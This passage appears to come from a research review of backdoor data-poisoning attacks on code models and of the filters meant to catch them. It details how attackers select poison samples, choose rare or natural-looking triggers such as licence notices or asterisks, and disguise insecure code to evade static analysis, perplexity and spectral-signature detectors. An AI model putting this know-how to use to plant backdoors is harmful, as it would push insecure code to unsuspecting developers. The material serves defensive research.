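*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* provides a check on this, because its main experiments appear to have used batches of 32. The paper studies whether an attacker can get by with fewer samples by choosing which functions to poison instead of picking them at random. On Devign, poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 22 functions, gave these success rates for CodeBERT:

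| Trigger | Unpoisoned model | Random choice | Best choice | Gain over unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 56.71% | 60.59% | 70.68% | 14.0 points |
| Grammatical dead code | 55.83% | 58.26% | 73.94% | 18.1 points |
| Assertion that is always true | 50.78% | 57.37% | 61.06% | 10.3 points |
| Renamed identifier | 63.43% | 89.18% | 92.83% | 29.4 points |
| Number written as an expression | 58.13% | 53.80% | 61.33% | 3.2 points |

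A clean detector already misses 56.71% of the defective functions, so the backdoor's effect is much smaller than its 70.68% success rate. Sun and colleagues measured a considerably lower baseline for clean CodeBERT detectors, about 31% on average, so success rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Carefully selecting which samples to poison clearly helped the attacker with dead code, but the gain for expressions was smaller than the variation between runs. Renaming should concern developers most, because about 22 renamed functions raised attack success by almost 26 points even when the attacker chose them at random. Careful selection added less than four more points.

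Adding poisoned samples helped the attack more than choosing them well. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, or about 66 functions, fixed dead code succeeded 89.56% of the time with random choice. Selection mattered more on other tasks. In duplicate-code detection, poisoning 80 of 80,000 pairs with fixed dead code succeeded 60.17% of the time with random choice and 93.60% with selection, compared with 8.20% for a clean model. In code repair, poisoning about 93 of 46,680 samples succeeded 57.76% of the time with random choice and 84.76% with selection.

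Results for random choice varied widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 38 and 30 points on these two tasks. An attacker who picked samples at random would therefore depend heavily on which ones he got. The main experiments assumed that he could select samples using a model just like the developer's, but using a different one lowered his results by at most 3 points in the settings tested.

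These numbers change what counts as good recall. If P is the number of samples the attacker plants and M is the number that must survive for the backdoor to work, a filter needs

recall > 1 − M/P

Sun and colleagues used 2,518 poisoned samples in their code-search experiments. If 20 remaining samples were enough to plant a backdoor, a filter would need recall above 99.2% to prevent it. KillBadCode's recall against the blended trigger on that task was 94.06%, which would leave about 150. These might still do no harm, because the figure of 20 comes from a different task and a batch size of one, but high recall doesn't guarantee safety on a large dataset. On Devign, recall of 95.67% would leave nine or ten of 219 poisoned samples, fewer than the 22 that had modest effects in most of the selection tests.

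### What an attacker gives up

Varying the trigger weakens an attack more when there are fewer poisoned samples, because a model trained on only five has little chance to learn what five different triggers have in common. Wang and colleagues found that, at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, fixed dead code worked better than grammatical dead code, which worked better than generated comments. At 0.05%, generated comments succeeded less than 0.34% of the time on CodeT5.

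The detection tests on AFRAIDOOR and STAB used a 5% poisoning rate, a hundred times that rate. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* reports that STAB also resisted filtering at other poisoning rates, but this doesn't establish that STAB would work with a few dozen samples. Renaming in the selection study worked with about 22 poisoned samples, but it used one fixed replacement name, which KillBadCode could pool across samples.

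An attacker with few poisoned samples also benefits from rarer tokens. Wang and colleagues put 96 words, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training samples, into the message of a fixed trigger. With ten poisoned samples in 10,000, the correlation between a word's frequency and attack success ranged from −0.11 to −0.40 across the three models. Symbols that never appeared in the training data had above-average attack success in 17 of 18 tests. The correlations are modest, but they give the attacker a reason to choose the tokens to which a 4-gram model trained on clean code assigns the lowest probability.

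Longer triggers also made the attack succeed more often. At a 0.05% poisoning rate, CodeT5+ produced the attacker's output 2.4% of the time when the trigger's message had one to five added words and 29.6% of the time when it had six to ten. Each added word makes the trigger easier for the model to learn, but it is also another token that a filter could flag.

Backdoors planted with so few samples can be fragile. Making CodeT5's choice of words more random nearly halved the success of both dead-code triggers at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but made almost no difference at 0.5%.

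All of this helps only if the developer has a detector that works with so few poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues tried spectral signatures, which looks for unusual internal representations, on datasets with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and 20 in 300,000, and it found none of them. The test was strict because it removed only 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, or 12 in the smaller dataset. A developer could accept losing 100, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the poisoned samples ranked just below the cutoff or far down the list.

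Counting labels might do better if the trigger is a rare token. Suppose that `rb` appears in 22 Devign functions, all of them poisoned and labelled "not defective". If each label were equally likely, the probability of all 22 having that label by chance would be 1 in 2²², or about one in four million, which would stand out even among thousands of tokens. A name used in only one project could produce the same pattern without poisoning, so the developer would still have to read the functions.

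DetBadCode, the extended version of KillBadCode, can't fully exploit this because it checks labels only for the ten tokens already selected using its language model. Running the label check first would avoid losing a rare trigger at that stage, though nobody in these studies tested it on so few samples. It wouldn't help against AFRAIDOOR, whose names need not recur. The problem could be even worse, because Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) found in *SteganoBackdoor* that poisoned samples for text models don't have to contain the trigger at all.

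## Whether the findings carry over to models that write code

Most of the detection results so far come from small models that label, rank or describe existing functions. Assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code write new code, and a detector that works on a defect classifier may not work on the files used to train an assistant. For example, a detector that counts labels can't be used there because the files have no labels.

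Some of the earlier results cover code repair and code translation, which both require a model to output a program. Sun and colleagues reported perfect recall for KillBadCode on repair. But each training sample for these tasks is a pair of input and output code, so *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* can describe attacks on classifiers and translators in much the same notation. A code-completion model learns from whole files, which changes what a filter can measure.

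### One text instead of two

Suppose a poisoned file has an opening x containing the trigger and a continuation y containing the insecure code the attacker wants the model to suggest. Unlike a classifier's label, y is part of the text, so a likelihood filter measures log p(y | x) as well as log p(x). This removes one of the main obstacles to detection, because an unlikely continuation raises the file's perplexity.

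How much this helps depends on how unusual the insecure code is, and programmers often write insecure code by accident. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) had an unpoisoned model complete files that called for a certain secure function. About 3% of its completions used the insecure alternative. If that share is a fair estimate of the probability, the insecure choice carries log₂(1/0.03), or about 5 bits of surprise, which adds about 0.005 bits to the per-token average of a 1,000-token file.

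The trigger also changes. An attacker who wants a defect detector to pass his flawed function can add `rb` to it, but he usually can't edit the files where other programmers use their assistants. He has to choose a trigger those files already contain. Rubel and colleagues give a licence notice and an import statement as examples. The choice determines who the victims are, so a company's copyright line would target that company's programmers.

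Using the victim's own licence notice as the trigger is a problem for any filter that screens prompts. ONION flags words that don't fit their context, but the notice fits the file and was there before the attack. Even with a perfect language model, ONION would have no basis for flagging it.

### What the attacks were designed to evade

The best-known attacks on code completion were mostly designed to evade static analysis, which looks for insecure code, not improbable text. Schuster and colleagues began this line of work in 2021. Their trigger was text typical of a particular repository or group of developers, such as a copyright notice, and they tested the attack against spectral signatures. Static analysis could find the insecure code because it appeared undisguised in the poisoned files.

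TrojanPuzzle, which Aghakhani and colleagues published in 2024, hides the insecure code in places like comments, which static analysis tools generally ignore. It also leaves out part of that code, and the model fills the gap with a word from the user's prompt. The trigger must therefore contain that word, which makes the attack harder to activate. A developer can defeat it by removing comments before training or by scanning the code the model suggests.

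CodeBreaker, the attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), puts the insecure code back among the working statements but disguises it. The trigger can be any text or code likely to appear in the victim's files. The disguised code got past five static analysis tools, and further disguise got it past language models asked to look for vulnerabilities. Because the attack keeps only the versions that all five tools miss, the static-analysis result shows that such versions exist, but not how often a tool would miss a disguise that hadn't been tested against it.

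Rubel and colleagues measured how much disguising insecure code affects static analysis. They ran Semgrep, which searches for known insecure patterns, on sets of 3,200 files, 2,800 of them altered. When the insecure code was undisguised, Semgrep flagged about 2,300 to 2,800 files for six of the seven vulnerabilities they tested. After they disguised it, Semgrep flagged at most 80 files in any set, all of them copies of a single file that would have triggered the rule anyway.

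None of this shows whether a likelihood filter would find the poisoned samples, because code disguised to evade a pattern search can still be code that a programmer would be unlikely to write.

### Three ways to look for surprise

Rubel and colleagues tested this directly, in what appears to be the most detailed perplexity experiment on a model that writes code. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code-completion model, on about 3 GB of Python files, with 2% of the samples poisoned. Most of the triggers were licence or copyright comments. To keep the insecure code out of the training data, they replaced a word in the comment and a word in the code of each poisoned copy with matching substitutes. The model learned how the two words were related, so when given the original comment, it could infer the word missing from the code.

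Rubel and colleagues gave each file three scores. The first, S_c, is the file's perplexity under a clean model, which should be higher for poisoned files because the substitute words are out of place. But when they removed the 2% of samples with the highest S_c, they caught at most 3.18% of the poison, whereas removing samples at random would have caught 2%. To catch 80% of the poison, they would have had to remove at least 48% of the data.

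Perplexity filters miss these triggers because the rest of the sample dilutes their effect. This also happens with single functions, but it is worse here because the samples are hundreds or thousands of tokens long. A word drawn at random from CodeGen's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens carries roughly 16 bits. If two such words add 30 bits to a file of 1,000 tokens, the average per token rises by 0.03 bits and the perplexity by about 2%. Perplexity varies far more than that among ordinary files. After training on clean data, the same model had a median perplexity of 2.37 on test files and a mean of 3.52, so some files must have been much less predictable than the typical one.

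The second score, S_p, reverses the logic. It uses the model trained on the suspect data, and the files with the lowest perplexity are the suspicious ones:

S_p = 1 / perplexity under the poisoned model

The fixed part of the trigger appears in many poisoned files, so the model memorises it and those files become unusually easy to predict. Filtering out such files worked well against nine of the ten attacks in the main experiments. Removing 2% of the data caught between 47% and 60% of the poison, and removing about 3% to 6% caught 80%. In the tenth attack, the trigger determines which words the model copies from the user's file, and catching 80% of the poison required removing 52% of the data.

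However, Rubel and colleagues had made their poisoned samples by copying 40 files about 210 times each, with small changes. They suspected that S_p was mostly finding these near-duplicates, so they tested it on a dataset for one vulnerability in which every poisoned sample came from a different file. Removing 2% of the data caught only 1% of the poison, which is worse than chance. To catch 80% of the poison, they had to remove about 72% of the data.

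The third score, S₁, looks inside the file. A poisoned model should predict the memorised part of the comment almost perfectly and then be surprised by the substitute word. The score is the largest jump between neighbouring tokens:

S₁ = max over i of (PPLᵢ / PPLᵢ₋₁)

Here PPLᵢ is the perplexity of a single token, which is one divided by its probability. If a token with probability 0.99 comes just before one with probability 1/1,000, the ratio is 990. But clean files also contain many such jumps, because a predictable bracket or dot often comes just before an unfamiliar name, and one jump is enough to give a file a high score. When Rubel and colleagues removed enough files to catch 80% of the poison, only 2.3% to 3.4% of the removed files were poisoned. About 2.5% of the whole dataset was poisoned, so for some attacks the score was no better than random selection.

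| Score | Suspicious files | Poison caught by removing 2% | Data removed to catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_c, clean model | High perplexity | 3.18% at most | At least 48% |
| S_p, poisoned model, near-duplicates present | Low perplexity | 47–60% for nine of ten attacks | 3–6% for nine of ten attacks |
| S_p, poisoned model, no near-duplicates | Low perplexity | 1% | About 72% |
| S₁, poisoned model | Large jump between tokens | Very little | More than 50% |

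These results support the view that a perplexity threshold can't find such triggers in whole files. They don't test whether pooling can, because all three scores are computed from one file at a time. The fixed part of the trigger would be a natural thing to pool. In most of the experiments it came from a licence line found in only 0.13% of the training files, and poisoning 2% of the dataset would make it more than ten times as common. A developer with a clean sample for comparison could notice the increase. But a repeated licence line would raise very little suspicion in a collection of source files, and the count alone wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the code further down.

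### Near-duplicates and the model's representations

Removing the near-duplicates also weakened the attack. Of the six attacks that Rubel and colleagues repeated, two lost much of their effect, but in the other four, 46% to 64% of completions still contained the insecure code when the trigger was present. Some of the loss may also have come from how they built the new samples. They inserted functions into unrelated files, which produced combinations a programmer would be unlikely to write.

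A developer gains less from S_p than the main experiments suggest. Removing near-duplicates from the dataset would already catch much of the poison that S_p finds, without training a model first. If the attacker avoids near-duplicates, S_p finds almost nothing.

Spectral signatures had the same weakness. When the data contained near-duplicates, removing 2% of it caught more than half the poison for every attack except the one that copies words from the user's file, and removing about 3% caught 80%. Without near-duplicates, removing 2% caught about 1.6% of the poison, and catching 80% required removing 86% of the dataset.

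Rubel and colleagues also read a handful of poisoned samples and compared their outlier scores. The unaltered copies of a file scored about the same as the copies with the trigger, and some clean files that happened to contain the trigger scored very low. The detector was responding to repetition in the data rather than to the backdoor. They used only the last layer of one small model. Another layer might work better, but a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell which one to choose.

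This matters for the argument that developers should examine the model instead of the text. Earlier tests on classifiers and summarisers found that fixed dead code was easy to detect in a model's representations. Here the trigger also had a fixed part, but the detector missed it nearly every time when the surrounding files differed.

Repairing the model worked better than searching the data. In fine-pruning, a developer switches off the neurons that are least active on clean code and then trains the model further on clean data. When Rubel and colleagues pruned 4% of the neurons, the share of insecure completions in one attack fell from 66% to 12%, compared with 11% without the trigger. Another attack partly survived the pruning and retraining. The further training used 3 GB of clean code, about as much as the original training set, and a developer with that much trusted code could have trained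 the model on it from the start.

Checking the finished model's general quality wouldn't have helped her, because every poisoned 350-million-parameter model had the same average perplexity on clean test files as the clean model, 3.52.

### A trigger found in one file in twelve

In a classifier, a common pattern makes a poor trigger because it already appears with many labels. One of the attacks by Rubel and colleagues seems to break this rule. Its trigger was the standard Apache License notice, which appeared in 8.24% of the files in their dataset. By the counting used for classifiers, poisoning 2% of the samples would mean that only about 20% of the files with the notice were poisoned. Yet 66% of completions contained the insecure code when the notice was present, compared with 5% when it was absent.

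The count is misleading because a completion model has to produce the attacker's output only where a file has the notice and the programmer is about to call one particular function. The poisoned samples all came from files that used that function. The trigger is therefore the combination of the notice and the coding task. Each is ordinary by itself, but few clean files have both, so most of the matching training examples can be poisoned even at a low overall rate.

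A natural-looking trigger could be both likely and learnable in this way. This is easier to arrange in code generation than in classification, because a defect detector must label every function.

Rubel and colleagues found that very common comments worked poorly as triggers at first, so they had to adjust the poisoned samples. They suspect that models learn to ignore text like licence notices because it appears in so many files without affecting the code. The amount of poisoned data also mattered. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, only 13% of completions with the Apache notice were insecure.

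A larger model wasn't consistently safer or more vulnerable. The table gives the share of insecure completions when the trigger was present, with 2% of the data poisoned:

| Trigger and vulnerability | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache License, unsafe file access | 66% | 37% | 67% |
| Copyright notice, weak password hashing | 68% | 2% | 19% |
| GNU licence line, unsafe file access | 64% | 77% | 73% |
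| GNU licence line, weak encryption | 57% | 69% | 13% |

The copyright attack failed on the larger models because it depended on the model writing only the first half of the number 2023, and these models tended to write the whole number. Incidental differences like this make it hard to predict how an attack will behave on a model ten or a hundred times larger. The perplexity scores are even harder to extrapolate, since Rubel and colleagues calculated them only for the smallest model.

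### Asterisks in a request

Some assistants write out their reasoning before they write the code, which gives an attacker another place to interfere. *SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked a model based on CodeLlama-7B that turns a programming request into a list of steps for a second model to follow. The trigger was a pair of asterisks around an important word, a common way to show emphasis, as in "Return the \*maximum\* element". The poisoned model then reversed a comparison in its steps, writing "less than" instead of "greater than", so the finished program would return the smallest element instead of the largest.

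The abstract describes this trigger as bypassing 61.90% of automated detection. The figure is actually the attack success rate that remained after ONION had filtered the requests, down from 80.95% without it. Jin and colleagues ran the same test on two much cruder triggers, which insert the meaningless word "bb" either once or three times:

| Trigger | First test set: before and after ONION | Second test set: before and after ONION |
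|---|---|---|
| Asterisks | 80.95%, 61.90% | 72.73%, 63.64% |
| "bb" three times | 76.19%, 57.14% | 68.18%, 63.64% |
| "bb" once | 47.62%, 28.57% | 59.09%, 40.91% |

The test sets were small. The percentages fit 21 requests in the first and 22 in the second, so ONION stopped four successful attacks for each trigger in the first set. In the second, it stopped two attacks that used asterisks, one that used "bb" three times, and four that used it once. The asterisks did no better against the filter than three copies of a nonsense word, so these results only weakly support the idea that a natural appearance defeats likelihood filters.

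The repeated "bb" comes from *BadPre* and probably survived because ONION left some copies in place, as it did in *BadPre*'s own tests. The numbers are also uncertain, because the paper's discussion of this test gives different figures. There, ONION stopped only one of 18 successful asterisk attacks on the first test set and four of 16 on the second.

People found the asterisks much harder to spot than "bb". Three graduate students who knew Python looked for poisoned requests. They found every request with three copies of "bb", 85.71% of those with one, and 3.17% of those with asterisks (two detections in 63 chances). The students knew about backdoors but not what these triggers looked like. Each set of requests mixed the three triggers, so the obvious "bb" may have drawn attention away from the asterisks. Jin and colleagues don't report how many clean requests the students flagged.

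As with AFRAIDOOR and BadCode, the triggers that are hard for human readers to find differ from those that are hard for ONION to find. The asterisks look ordinary to a person because people use them, so they are harder to catch in manual review.

The poisoning rate in this experiment was also higher than it looks. Jin and colleagues poisoned 540 of 9,000 training samples, or 6%, but only 754 samples were suitable for the attack, so they altered about 72% of the examples from which the model could learn the relevant comparison. With 90 poisoned samples, or 1% of the dataset, the attack succeeded on only three of the 21 requests in the first test set and one of the 22 in the second. A developer who grouped the training data by task might notice that most examples about finding a maximum had reversed comparisons, even though each request looked normal.

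### Checking what the model writes

A code generator outputs a program, which a developer can inspect in ways that she can't inspect a label. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a tool that inspects generated code without needing the training data, the trigger or access to the model's internals.

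The developer first names a type of vulnerability and supplies ordinary prompts for which the right completion is secure. CodeScan then works through a vocabulary one token at a time:

1. It adds the token to the end of every prompt and collects the model's completions.
2. It converts the completions to syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, so that differences in variable names or file names don't matter.
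3. It looks for a structure that keeps recurring across different prompts.
4. It asks a language model whether that structure contains the vulnerability, and reports the code model as poisoned if it does.

The method relies on the fact that a poisoned model, given the first token of the attacker's code, tends to write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, also uses this fact but looks for completions that match token by token. It does badly on code because ordinary code is so repetitive that many harmless tokens also lead to nearly identical completions. For example, a model that starts with `month` may list the months of the year whatever the prompt. BAIT also misses attacks when the model writes the same insecure structure with different names. Even when Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token, it recovered the attacker's code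 in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

Code is predictable, which made perplexity filters seem promising, but this causes false alarms for a method that looks for unusually predictable output. The S_p score of Rubel and colleagues has a similar problem, since a file can have low perplexity simply because it is conventional.

CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98 across 117 models, covering four attacks, three types of vulnerability and models as large as CodeLlama-34B. This is the strongest detection result for code generators discussed here, and CodeScan does not rely on the likelihood of the training text. It also detects attacks that have no trigger, which a detector that searches for triggers would miss. In these attacks, the poisoned model suggests insecure code to anyone working on the relevant task.

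CodeScan's main limitation is that the developer has to name the vulnerability in advance. Yan and colleagues reasonably argue that security auditors already work from lists of well-known vulnerabilities, but an attacker could choose something that isn't on the list. SABER's reversed comparison, for example, is an ordinary programming error and not a recognised security flaw. CodeScan also evaluates the model as a whole, so a developer who gets a positive result still doesn't know which files to remove.

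### Tests on current models

CodeGen and CodeLlama date from 2022 and 2023, and even the largest model tested is thought to be much smaller than the leading commercial assistants. A brief search found no 2026 test of a likelihood filter on the training data of a current large code model. The closest was *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), which studies backdoors in the written instructions people use to customise an assistant, rather than in training data. The defences it compares include ONION, with CodeGPT measuring perplexity.

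An instruction backdoor can be a fluent English sentence that tells the assistant to behave differently under a certain condition. There may be no odd word for a filter to delete, and no set of poisoned samples across which it could add up small effects. But the rule is written out in the instruction, and the other defences in the comparison ask a language model to read it and check its meaning for a suspicious condition, which a perplexity score doesn't measure.

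Pooling has not been tested on whole files of training data. A dataset for a large assistant contains many languages, long files, comments and documentation, so a clean sample of about 2,000 functions, the size KillBadCode used, would lack many harmless tokens. The filter would probably need a much larger sample to keep false positives down, and the developer would have to be sure all of it was clean.
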